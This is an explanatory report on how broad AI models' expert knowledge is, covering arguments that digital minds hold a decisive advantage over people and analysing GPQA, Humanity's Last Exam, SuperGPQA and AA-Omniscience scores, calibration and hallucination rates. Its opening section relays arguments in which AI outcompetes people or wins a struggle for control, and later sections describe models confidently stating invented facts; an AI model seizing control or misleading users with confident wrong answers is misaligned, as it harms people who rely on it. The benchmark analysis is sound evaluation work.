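# Expert knowledge in many fields at once: how far one AI model has it, and what advantage it gives

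## What it means for one model to be expert in many fields

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. The same model can answer questions about drug interactions, leases and prime numbers, and on many such questions its answers match those of trained professionals. No single person covers that range. How deep the coverage goes in each field is harder to establish, as is whether it gives the model an advantage over people who know one field well. Both questions bear on a long-running argument about whether people could compete with advanced AI at all.

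### The competition argument

The argument is that digital systems have properties that brains lack and that help with nearly any intellectual task. A digital system that reached roughly human skill would therefore soon far outperform people in the labour market or, in the most pessimistic versions of the argument, in a struggle for control of the world. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) is an early survey of these properties. The philosopher John Danaher, discussing that survey for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, named the claim the "Decisive Advantage Thesis".

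The simplest advantage is speed. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in an excerpt that AI Impacts republished as *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, compares a neuron's peak rate of about 200 signals a second with a microprocessor's two billion cycles a second. The excerpt also says that people can hold only four or five chunks of information in mind at once, while computers have no comparable limit. Bostrom points out elsewhere that a new copy of an artificial intellect starts with everything its predecessors learned. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that if AI systems became as good as experts at AI research and cost about as much to run as today's, one leading developer's computers could run enough copies to do the work of at least millions of top researchers, whereas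 such companies now employ thousands.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares combine all three items in *Won't machines be fundamentally uncreative, or otherwise fatally flawed?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare people facing such systems to dodos facing human settlers, and see no reason to expect the machines to have a hidden flaw that would make the contest even.

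Neither Bostrom's list of ten advantages nor Sotala's survey treats breadth of expertise as a separate advantage, but it follows indirectly from large storage and the ability to pass a mastered skill from one system to all the others. Sotala counts specialization as a strength, because a mind that could build itself a new module for each kind of task might eventually outperform biological minds in every domain.

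Recent descriptions of advanced AI emphasize breadth. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, defines "powerful AI" as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, running in millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI risk, likens an advanced system to a hive of "supergeniuses in various fields". *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (Qureshi, 2026) uses bank tellers to show why breadth would matter for jobs. Cash machines did not put all tellers out of work, because tellers could move to other tasks. A machine that also ran the bank's IT, advised its customers and contributed to company strategy would leave them few tasks to move to.

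Nearly all of this is prediction. Amodei thinks powerful AI could be one to two years away but might take much longer, and Sotala calls it an open question how far digital minds could realize their advantages. Several writers, however, think AI already has breadth. The economist Noah Smith argues in Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today* that current AI is superintelligent, partly because it can read an entire scientific literature in a few minutes and extract many of the basic conclusions. MIT Sloan reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, says AI models have a thousand times the knowledge of a human. JonLuca argues in *The Last Renaissance Man* that models can apply the expertise of the smartest person in every relevant field to one goal at once. Checking such claims requires a list of fields, a level of skill and a human to compare with.

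Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* argues that chess is a misleading guide to other tasks. Chess has simple, fixed rules and hides nothing from the players, so better algorithms and more computing power always help. In translating a document, inventing a technology or running an organization, knowledge matters at least as much as computing power, and one kind of knowledge can't substitute for another. If that is right, the competition argument depends less on speed and copying than its proponents suppose, and more on what the models know in each field.

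### How one model comes to cover many fields

Earlier machine-learning systems each learned one task, such as predicting house prices or playing Go. A large language model (LLM) starts with pretraining, in which it repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in a huge collection, and the training software adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to make the right continuation more likely. No one chooses a field for the model, and the collection includes the public web, so case reports, court judgments and engineering manuals all shape the same weights. In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng credits pretraining with making the knowledge of LLMs far more general than that of earlier algorithms.

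No person could read as much as a large model is trained on. Bostrom remarks that people take in information so slowly that it is unclear whether anyone fills their long-term memory in a lifetime. If no one does, study time limits the breadth of human knowledge, not memory capacity. *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (Hinton, 2023) describes how digital training gets around that limit. Thousands of identical copies of a model each process a different dataset. The software works out how each copy's weights should change, averages the changes and applies the average to every copy. A copy that has just processed cardiology and a copy that has just processed tax law end up with identical weights, which carry something of both. People can't share knowledge this way, so a physicist has to teach quantum mechanics to a colleague slowly.

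This pooling happens during training, so it is narrower than the kind Bostrom had in mind, where a billion copies might synchronize their knowledge every hour. A released model normally keeps its weights fixed while people use it, so if one user explains a local building rule, the copy that serves the next user does not learn it.

Training on web text improved models only up to a point. Ng writes that to make a model do well in a niche of healthcare or finance, researchers may now have to find or generate a lot of text about it, then clean, deduplicate and paraphrase it. For a skill such as using a web browser, developers build simulated environments where the model practises a narrow set of tasks by trial and error. Chan and colleagues write that recent progress in mathematics and coding has come from letting a model generate its own attempts and learn from whether they succeed. This works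 because a computer can check the attempts quickly, but advances in biology might have to wait for experiments, which are slower, noisier and more expensive. Models developed in these ways would probably know something about whatever people write about online, and be much more skilled where a company has paid for data or a computer can check the answers.

Ng does not think such coverage makes a model general in the way a person is. He notes that a typical human has seen vastly less text and had far less practice using computers, yet generalizes to a far wider range of tasks. Even after pretraining on the whole public web, an LLM struggles to write in certain styles that many editors could adopt, or to use simple websites reliably. He suggests that people may generalize better because they learn continuously, have better ways of representing what they see, and use mechanisms nobody yet understands.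 Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) take a compatible view in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, where they write that AI systems have passed expert scores on a growing set of well-specified tasks, while people keep a decisive lead in learning from few examples and handling novel problems.

Ng's examples may become outdated sooner than his general point. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure "jaggedness", the unevenness of a model's abilities relative to people's. The method converts each test result into a z-score, z = (x − μ)/σ, where x is the model's score, μ the human average and σ the human standard deviation. It caps extreme values so that one exceptional strength does not outweigh the rest. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, people averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points. Google's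 Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41% (z = −1.02), and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 75% (z = 0.47). On a mathematics competition, the same two models were already well above the human average, with z-scores of 1.99 and 2.29.

The standard deviation of a model's z-scores, which Morris and colleagues call the jaggedness index, fell from 1.50 to 0.91 between the two models. With only two tests, this comparison illustrates the method but is weak evidence about Gemini as a whole. Still, on one task where the average person had beaten the earlier model, the next generation beat the average person. This result does not test Ng's claim that people need far less practice to learn something new.

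Researchers disagree about how general people are. Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues raise the question in an abstract reprinted in New Savanna's *The intelligent AI-based instruments of the future* (2026), and they want AI to embrace specialization. Morris and colleagues concede that no single person is equally good at everything.

### The terms, applied to a hospital

Suppose a city plans a hospital wing with isolation rooms for patients with airborne infections. The planners need expertise in medicine, law and engineering, and they ask one model their questions.

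Breadth is the number of fields in which one model performs at a stated level. This number depends on the level chosen. A model that could pass a student examination in all three of the planners' fields has a breadth of three at that level, but its breadth may be zero at the level of the people who write the textbooks. Recall breadth is breadth measured by questions that each belong to a single field, such as which infections travel through the air, who is liable if a contractor's design fails, or how much air a given fan can move in an hour.

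Integration means solving a problem that requires combining knowledge from two or more fields. For example, an isolation room is kept at lower air pressure than the corridor outside so that germs do not drift out. If the corridor catches fire, the same pressure difference can pull smoke towards the patient. To decide how the fans should run when the alarm sounds, planners have to consider infection control, fire regulations and ventilation together. A model could answer every single-field question correctly and still miss this danger. JonLuca distinguishes having access to a library from being able to think with all its books at once, and adds that a tool in one field can go unnoticed for decades by people in another who need it.

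Depth is how close a model comes to performing as well as the leading specialists in a field. In the hospital case, the standard for medicine might be a physician who has run an isolation ward through an outbreak.

Reliability covers how consistently a model is right and whether it declines to answer when it lacks the information. If the city had a by-law on hospital exits that appeared nowhere in the model's training data, a reliable model would decline to answer questions about it, while an unreliable one might produce a plausible by-law that does not exist. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about nine in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence should be correct. Margondai and colleagues list calibrated self-knowledge among the areas where people are still decisively ahead.

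An advantage is realized if somebody has measured it in an existing system against a specified person or group. If the model and the city's reviewers check the same drawings and the model finds more of the errors, it has a realized advantage over those reviewers at that task. Amodei's forecast of millions of copies, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner, describes a predicted advantage.

### Four human comparators

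A model could be tested against specialists working in their own field, such as physicians answering medical questions. The specialists' score on the same questions, under stated conditions, is the expert baseline. According to Qureshi, many models have exceeded this baseline since early 2025 on GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions. A physician answering questions on planning law is working outside their field and is much easier to outscore, though a search engine and an afternoon to use it would raise the physician's score. A team of specialists, one for each field, who can talk to each other is likely to be the hardest to outscore.

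Morris and colleagues single out a representative sample of adults and a sample of experts as baselines for measuring a model. They warn that tools such as search engines could substantially change how well both people and models perform. Neither baseline represents a team, and even an average over many experts describes one typical expert.

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the planners have 60 questions, 20 from each of three fields. The model gets 14 of 20 right in every field. Each specialist gets 18 right in their own field and 5 in each of the other two, or 12 in each of those with a search engine.

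| Who answers | Medicine | Law | Engineering | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model | 14 | 14 | 14 | 42 |
| A physician | 18 | 5 | 5 | 28 |
| The physician with a search engine | 18 | 12 | 12 | 42 |
| A physician, a lawyer and an engineer | 18 | 18 | 18 | 54 |

The physician outscores the model 18 to 14 in medicine but loses 14 to 5 in law. Over the whole set of questions, the same model easily outscores the unaided physician, ties with the physician who can search, and finishes 12 questions behind the team.

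The pattern holds more generally. Suppose a specialist gets a share s of questions right in their own field and a share o right in any other, while the model gets a share m right in every field. Across k fields with equally many questions each, one specialist averages (s + (k − 1)o)/k. With s = 0.9 and o = 0.25, as in the table, the average is 0.9 for one field, about 0.58 for two, 0.47 for three and 0.32 for ten. A model with m = 0.7 therefore does worse than the specialist on a job that needs only the specialist's field, but better on a job that needs two or more, by a margin that grows with the number of fields. A team with one specialist per field averages s for any number of fields, so to do better against such a team on questions of this kind, the model would need a higher m rather than more fields.

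This assumes that the team's members work as well together as they do apart, and real teams often don't. Sotala mentions groupthink, the loss of efficiency as organizations grow, and small interest groups that take over an organization's goals. The physician, the lawyer and the engineer might each answer perfectly for their own field and never notice the smoke. Sotala also reports a contrary view from the writer James Bach, who argues that corporations and universities are already intelligent agents more powerful than any individual, so advanced AI would give organizations more power but not a new kind of power. If he is right, the planners might do best to give the model to the team, and they would learn little about that option by testing the model alone.

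Cost and time also complicate the comparison. Three specialists may need weeks to agree on a report that a model drafts in minutes, so a model that answers a smaller share of questions correctly can still produce more correct answers per day. Anyone who compares a model with a team has to state whether the team's members could confer, which tools they had and how long they worked.

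## Specialist exams: GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam

### GPQA's two human scores

GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that David Rein and colleagues published in 2023. It is now too easy for the newest models, but it is still useful for studying breadth of knowledge because specialists in each question's field and specialists in other fields answered the same questions.

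People who held a PhD or were studying for one wrote the GPQA questions. Other specialists in each question's field got about 65% right. People with similar training in a different field got about 34% right, even though they had unrestricted access to the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average. Picking one of the four options at random would give 25%.

So searching added at most nine points to the outsiders' score, unless they would have done worse than chance without it. In the hospital example, a search engine raised the physician's score in law from 5 to 12 correct answers out of 20, a gain of 35 percentage points. That is far more than we should expect on questions as hard as GPQA's.

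With the measured values s = 0.65 and o = 0.34, the formula for one specialist working across k = 3 fields gives an average of (0.65 + 2 × 0.34)/3, or about 44%, if the specialist answers equally many questions from each science. Three specialists who each answer only questions from their own science average 65%.

Some of those correct answers are lucky guesses. If a person knows a share q of the answers and picks at random for the rest, they score q + (1 − q)/4 on average. A score of 65% then corresponds to knowing 53% of the answers, and 34% to knowing 12%. By this estimate, the lone specialist knows about 26% of the answers across the three sciences, half as much as the team. The true shares are probably a little lower, because even an outsider can often rule out an option or two and so guess better than chance.

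In 2023 the best system built on OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 39%, which was above the outsiders' score but below the lone specialist's average of 44% and the team's 65%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a reported score of 96% in September 2026.

The 96% figure comes from GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both specialist checkers had answered correctly and most outsiders had missed. The human scores of 65% and 34% come from a larger pool, which includes questions that specialists got wrong. Subtracting 65 from 96 therefore compares results on two different sets of questions. The way Rein and colleagues selected the Diamond questions nearly guarantees that specialists would score above 65% on them and outsiders below 34%. Since the model scored 96%, no group of people could beat it on Diamond by more than four points, or about eight questions.

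An exam with so little room left for higher scores can't separate the newest models. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, now lists GPQA Diamond among its legacy tests on its methods page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The thezvi newsletter post *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* lists the tests in the graphs OpenAI published when it released GPT-6.2 Astra in late November 2026. The list includes neither GPQA nor Humanity's Last Exam, which was meant to replace tests like GPQA.

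### Questions chosen because models failed them

That exam is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI organized it because they wanted something harder than MMLU, an older multiple-choice exam in many subjects on which leading models had scored above 90%. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes its 2,500 public questions in more than a hundred subjects. A revised account appeared in *Nature* as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026).

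Nearly 1,000 people at more than 500 institutions wrote the questions for Humanity's Last Exam, most of them professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees. The organizers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions, $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship of the paper. Every question needed a short, unambiguous answer that a quick web search would not find. One question is how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports, and another is how to translate a Palmyrene inscription from a Roman tombstone. About 24% of the questions are multiple choice, with at least five options, and the others require an exact answer. Around 14% include an image.

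Before any reviewer saw a question, the organizers' software tested it on several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1. Exact-answer questions passed only if every model got them wrong, but multiple-choice questions could pass with one correct answer, since that might have been luck. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees helped improve these, and the organizers and a group of trained reviewers chose the final set. They kept some questions private to check later whether models had merely learned the public ones.

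The organizers removed most of the questions that models could answer, so a score of 8% does not mean that a model knows 8% of what experts know. Nobody has measured what share of expert knowledge the remaining questions represent.

The filter also affects comparisons between the earliest models. o1 had already failed nearly all the exact-answer questions once, so most of its points came from getting them right on a second try. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, did not have this disadvantage because it was not used to filter the questions. Phan and colleagues attribute the scores just above zero to randomness in the models' answers, and warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

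Guessing at random among five options on every multiple-choice question would earn up to about 5% of the whole exam. GPT-4o scored 2.7%. It probably fell below the guessing rate because the filter had removed many of the questions it happened to guess correctly.

### From 8% to 25% in the published papers

The table combines results from the preprint and the *Nature* article. No model had web search or other tools. The full set includes the questions with images, which some models cannot process. Calibration error, in the last column, measures how far a model's stated confidence is from its accuracy.

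| Model | Questions | Accuracy | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | Full set | 2.7% | 89 |
| o1 | Full set | 8.0% | 83 |
| o1 | Text only | 7.8% | 84 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Text only | 8.5% | 73 |
| o3-mini (high) | Text only | 13.4% | 80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Full set | 7.8% | 75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Full set | 21.6% | 72 |
| GPT-5 | Full set | 25.3% | 50 |

On the full set, the best published score rose from 8.0% for o1 at the start of 2025 to 25.3% for GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August. Models score higher when they have access to tools. In November 2025, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.5% without tools and 45.8% with web search and code execution. Comparing the 45.8% with GPT-5's 25.3% would make the improvement between the two models look like about 20 points instead of about 12, because about eight of those points come from the tools.

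The exam also changed. Scale AI announced 3,000 questions at the first public release. An interim version had 2,700, and the best model on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* leaderboard got 18.81% of those right. The organizers later removed questions with errors. They also removed questions that a model could answer only with a search tool, if a person confirmed that the answer was easy to find. A score from early 2025 may therefore refer to a somewhat different exam.

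Training data may also affect scores. Once the questions were public, developers could train on them, deliberately or by accident, so the *Nature* article lists later models separately. Scores on the private questions would show how much this matters, but Scale AI's page for the interim version gives none.

The *Nature* article groups six models' answers by length in tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Accuracy rose steadily with each doubling of length until about 16,000 tokens and then fell. The organizers conclude that a larger reasoning budget is not always better. Another possible explanation is that models write their longest answers to the questions they find hardest.

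Artificial Analysis now lists the original exam as a legacy test too, and uses a version called HLE-Diamond in its main index.

### Confident wrong answers

The organizers asked each model to state its confidence in every answer, from 0% to 100%. They then grouped answers with similar confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The calibration error is √(Σ (nᵢ/N)(cᵢ − aᵢ)²), where group i has nᵢ of the N answers, an average confidence of cᵢ and an accuracy of aᵢ. The error for o1 was 83 points, the same as for a model that stated 91% confidence in every answer and got 8% right.

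GPT-5 did much better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on this measure, with an error of 50 against 72. Its accuracy was less than four points higher, which explains little of the difference, so its stated confidence must have been closer to its actual performance. An error of 50 is still large. A model would get it by claiming 75% confidence on every answer and being right a quarter of the time.

The grading software recorded 100% confidence when a model gave none, which may have inflated these errors. The papers don't report how often this happened.

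Accuracy on HLE also doesn't reward a model for leaving a question blank instead of guessing, because wrong and blank answers both score zero. Some newer tests deduct points for wrong answers.

High accuracy doesn't guarantee consistency either. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts came in families of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on single attempts, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and variants.

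This can happen because each extra attempt is another chance to fail. If a model has a 97% chance of succeeding on each of four independent attempts, it has only an 89% chance of succeeding on all four. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in that test, so the drop might be smaller on written science questions. But GPT-6 Astra's 96% on GPQA Diamond doesn't by itself show whether it would get the same questions right every time.

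### What a total can hide

Mathematics makes up 41% of HLE. Biology and medicine make up 11%, computer science and AI 10%, physics 9%, the humanities and social sciences 9%, a mixed category 9%, chemistry 7%, and engineering 4%. The organizers emphasized mathematics to test reasoning that they consider useful in many fields.

An invented example shows the effect on totals. The weights are HLE's, with related subjects merged, and the scores are made up.

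| Subjects | Weight | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 41% | 80% | 54% |
| Physics, chemistry, biology and medicine | 27% | 50% | 54% |
| Computing and engineering | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| Humanities, social sciences and other | 18% | 12% | 54% |
| Total | 100% | 54% | 54% |

The totals are equal, but Model A reaches 50% in only two of the four fields, while Model B reaches it in all four. A ten-point improvement in mathematics would raise Model A's total by 4.1 points, while the same improvement in engineering would raise it by 0.4.

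Real scores show a weaker version of this. On the text-only questions, o3-mini beat DeepSeek-R1 by 13.4% to 8.5%, mostly because it answered 18.6% of the mathematics questions correctly, compared with DeepSeek-R1's 9.1%. DeepSeek-R1 led in the humanities by 10.4% to 5.2% and in engineering by 14.5% to 6.5%. If all eight categories counted equally, o3-mini's lead would shrink from 4.9 points to about 1.5.

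The small categories have too few questions to show much on their own. The engineering percentages are consistent with a set of 62 questions, of which DeepSeek-R1 got nine right and o3-mini four, and a difference of five questions could easily be chance. The exam is described as covering more than a hundred subjects with 2,500 questions. Many subjects therefore have only a few questions each, so the exam measures breadth across broad categories better than across individual fields.

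### Disputed answers in chemistry and biology

Reviewers of HLE did not have to check a question's full solution if that would take more than five minutes. In July 2025, FutureHouse, a research organization that builds AI tools for science, published an audit of the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the auditors used independent specialists and an AI agent that searches the scientific literature. Peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* puts the share of wrong or misleading answers slightly lower, and adds that FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

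The filter probably contributed to the problem. If the official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly appears to fail, and the question passes the filter. Suppose that 3% of the 70,000 attempts, or 2,100, had wrong official answers and that nearly all of those passed the filter. They would make up about 16% of the 13,000 questions that went to reviewers, and reviewers with five minutes per question would miss some of the errors.

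*SuperGPQA* (2025), a much larger exam discussed below, took the opposite approach. When several models chose the same wrong option, it treated the question as suspect and had specialists spend more than 30 minutes solving it again with web access. Many of these questions did have problems. In other cases the models seemed to have memorized wrong solutions from exercise websites, so their agreement could not settle whether the models or the answer key was right.

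HLE's organizers had audited the exam themselves before its release. In two rounds, they had people solve samples of questions in full and gave the question writers a chance to respond. Each sample had 300 questions according to the preprint and 200 according to the *Nature* article. After the second round, the organizers estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public answers. With a sample of 200, that estimate has a margin of error of about five percentage points.

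The organizers answered FutureHouse with a separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions, which found disagreement on about 18% of them. They say the figure would have been 25%, close to FutureHouse's, if one dissenting reviewer had been enough to flag a question. In several cases, only one reviewer knew of the decades-old paper or basic concept that confirmed the official answer. The organizers also argue that some answers rest on contributors' unpublished experiments, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option.

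The argument for several reviewers is convincing. The argument about unpublished experiments is less convincing, because outsiders can't check the official answer. A model that follows the published literature could be marked wrong even if the literature is right. By the organizers' own figures, experts dispute roughly one answer in six. If most of the disputed answers are wrong, a model with perfect knowledge would score only about 85%. This limit hardly mattered when the best models scored 8%, but it matters more as scores approach it.

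### No expert baseline for the whole exam

HLE has no expert baseline like GPQA's, because neither the preprint nor the *Nature* article reports a human panel that took the whole exam. The audits checked whether the official answers were correct but did not measure how many questions a specialist would get right. When HLE's organizers describe a gap between models and human experts, they rely on the fact that someone knew the answer to each question.

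A different person usually knew the answer to each question on Humanity's Last Exam. Suppose the exam covers a hundred equally large subjects, and a specialist can answer 90% of the questions in one of them and guesses on the rest. The specialist's own subject adds 0.9% to the score and multiple-choice guesses add about 5%, for a total of roughly 6%. On those assumptions, o1 already scored higher in early 2025, with 8.0%, while knowing far less about the specialist's subject. A mathematician would do better than this specialist because the exam gives more weight to mathematics, though few mathematicians know every branch it covers.

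A panel with one specialist for every subject might get most of the undisputed questions right. No model in the two papers scores close to that. Without human results, nobody can say how a smaller team, of five specialists for example, would score.

### The fields that exams leave out

*SuperGPQA* comes from the research group M-A-P, ByteDance's Seed laboratory and 2077.AI. It has 26,529 multiple-choice questions in 285 graduate-level disciplines, with at least 50 in each. *SuperGPQA* criticizes popular exams for concentrating on fields such as mathematics, physics and law and neglecting agriculture, light industry and service-related disciplines. This gap in testing makes weaknesses in the neglected fields harder to notice, but it doesn't show that models have them.

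Most of the questions come from textbooks and exercise collections. Specialists chose the sources, and students at leading Chinese universities rewrote the material as English multiple-choice questions. The questions have nearly ten options on average, so random guessing would score about 10%. The best model in early 2025, DeepSeek-R1, scored 61.82%. GPT-4o improved from 39.76% to 44.40% over three versions released in 2024.

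DeepSeek-R1 also scored fairly evenly across levels of difficulty, with 63.59% on the easy questions and 56.87% on the hard ones. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a much smaller model, fell from 44.82% to 19.97%. The team describes stronger models as more balanced on this basis. But similar scores on easy and hard questions don't show that a model's knowledge is even across fields, since it could do equally well on easy and hard physics and still know little about farming.

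Even in an exam designed for breadth, science, engineering and medicine supply 77.2% of the questions. Agriculture has 485 questions, or 1.8%, so a 30-point drop in a model's agriculture score would lower its total by only about half a point. Light industry is not one of the exam's 13 top-level disciplines, so the main results show no separate score for it.

The kind of question also differs between fields. About 66% of the science questions and 55% of the engineering questions involve calculation, compared with 1.4% in agriculture and 0.5% in law. A model that gets better at calculation could therefore gain many points overall without learning anything new about agriculture or law, and an observer might mistake the higher total for broader knowledge.

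Scores in individual disciplines are imprecise. In a discipline with 50 questions, chance can move the score of a model with a true accuracy of 60% by about 14 points in either direction. For all of agriculture, which has more questions, the margin is about four points. Rankings within a small discipline are therefore unreliable unless the differences are large. The exam is better suited to finding fields where a model fails badly, which is what a hospital planner or a farm adviser would most want to know.

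### What a short answer cannot show

The organizers' *Nature* article on HLE says that a high score "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities or artificial general intelligence". It describes the exam as a test of structured academic problems, as distinct from open-ended research and creative problem-solving.

Reviewers had to give zero to any question that began "Give a proof of" or "Explain why", because software could not grade the answer reliably. They also had to give zero to questions about ethics, and questions that depended on personal interpretation were not allowed. The grading software compared only a model's final answer with the official one, so a model that reached the right number through faulty reasoning got full credit. The organizers encouraged contributors who noticed this to rewrite their questions.

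Much specialist work involves answering the kinds of question these exams exclude. A lawyer who advises the planners of the isolation wing has to explain why one reading of a regulation is safer than another, and an engineer has to decide which facts about the building matter before calculating anything. An exam question supplies the relevant facts and is known to have an answer. Tests built from open-ended professional tasks are closer to this work, but they need people to judge the results.

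Contributors to HLE also filed each question under the one subject they thought fitted best. Some questions may well need knowledge from two fields, but the scores by subject don't show whether a model combined them. Like GPQA and *SuperGPQA*, the exam mainly measures breadth of recall, along with the reasoning that its harder problems require.

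## Knowing when not to answer: the AA-Omniscience test

### Users who cannot check the answer

An exam score counts right answers, but someone who relies on a model also acts on the wrong ones. In the hospital example, the model got 14 of 20 questions right in every field. A physician would probably notice some of the six mistakes in its medical answers, but couldn't tell the six mistakes in planning law from the correct answers. Breadth is most useful to people who ask about fields they don't know, and they are the least able to spot an error. Accuracy alone therefore overstates how much of a model's breadth they can use.

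Many users don't check at all. Landymore's *Analysis Finds That Google's AI Overviews Are Providing Misinformation at a Scale* cites a report that only 8% of users double-checked an AI's answer, and an experiment in which people followed wrong AI answers nearly 80% of the time. The article doesn't describe how either study worked, so the figures are rough.

A model could protect such users by declining to answer when it lacks the information, but most exams don't reward this. IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations* describes an OpenAI study that traces hallucination, or presenting invented facts as true, partly to the way researchers score models. Most tests, like Humanity's Last Exam, give zero for both wrong and blank answers. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini had a higher accuracy score than a smaller GPT-5 model, but it also guessed far more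 often and was wrong 75% of the time.

### Six thousand questions written by GPT-5

In November 2025, Artificial Analysis released *AA-Omniscience*, a test that penalizes wrong guesses (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in six domains: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a combined domain of science, engineering and mathematics. These domains account for 44% of wages in the United States. The test measures whether models hold back answers that are likely to be wrong, whereas Humanity's Last Exam requires them to state their confidence as a number.

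An automated system built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative, recent sources, and people reviewed its output. The system revised or removed questions that were ambiguous or that only made sense to someone who had the source. For example, it narrowed a question about a case on remoteness of damage in contract law by specifying a 2020 Privy Council decision, and it dropped a question about when a page of Python documentation was last changed. Artificial Analysis also ran the questions on models from many companies and used the results to keep the set difficult, so, as with Humanity's Last Exam, a model's score doesn't measure how much of specialists' knowledge it has.

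Every question has a short, exact answer. One asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8, so 25 counts as partially correct and 28.0 as incorrect, while a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. Grading can be strict. In a question about a version of the software package NumPy, "1.5" is incorrect when the official answer is "1.5.0". At launch, Artificial Analysis used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to grade the answers because it agreed with human graders more closely than the other models the company tried.

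The models have no web search or other tools. Their instructions state that admitting they don't know is better than giving a wrong answer, but not how many points they lose for a wrong answer.

### How the scoring works

Let c be the number of correct answers, p the number of partially correct ones, i the number of incorrect ones, and a the number of abstentions. The main score, the Omniscience Index, is

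100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a).

A right answer adds a point, a wrong answer subtracts one, and partial answers and abstentions count as zero. The index runs from −100 to 100, and a model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores zero.

The hallucination rate is i/(p + i + a). Its denominator contains only the questions the model did not get right, so it measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. The rate is easy to misread. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* defines it as incorrect answers divided by all answers, then reports that Gemini 3 Pro had 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate. Under that definition, correct and incorrect answers would add up to 142% of the questions.

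Suppose two models each answer 100 questions, with no partially correct answers.

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 55 | 40 |
| Wrong | 40 | 10 |
| Abstentions | 5 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 55% | 40% |
| Omniscience Index | 15 | 30 |
| Hallucination rate | 40/45 = 89% | 10/60 = 17% |
| Wrong share of the answers given | 40/95 = 42% | 10/50 = 20% |

Model A would rank first on an ordinary exam. But a physician with a legal question would be safer with Model B, because one in five of its answers is wrong, compared with two in five of Model A's.

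For someone who can't check the answers, the share of given answers that are wrong matters most, and it can differ greatly from the hallucination rate. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, had the lowest hallucination rate at launch, 26%. But it got only 16% of the questions right, which means it answered about 22% wrongly, and more than half of its definite answers were wrong. Jackson and colleagues suggest that such models may suit systems that can pass difficult questions to a search tool.

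### More right answers or fewer wrong ones

At launch, only three of the 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, with 4.8, followed by GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. A model that refused every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but GPT-5 gave so many wrong answers that its index was about −10.

The table shows results per 100 questions for some leading models since then. Some entries are calculated from the published accuracy, index or hallucination rate, and rows may not add up to 100 because of rounding. Version 1.1 of the test, from October 2026, has different questions.

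| Model | Version | Right | Wrong | Partial or abstained | Index | Hallucination rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1 | 36 | 31 | 33 | 5 | 48% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 1 | 39 | 49 | 12 | −10 | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 54 | 41 | 5 | 13 | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 55 | 22 | 23 | 33 | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 (high) | 1 | 56 | 38 | 6 | 18 | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 65 | 22 | 13 | 43 | 63% |
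| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 46 | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59 | 5 | 37 | 54 | 11% |

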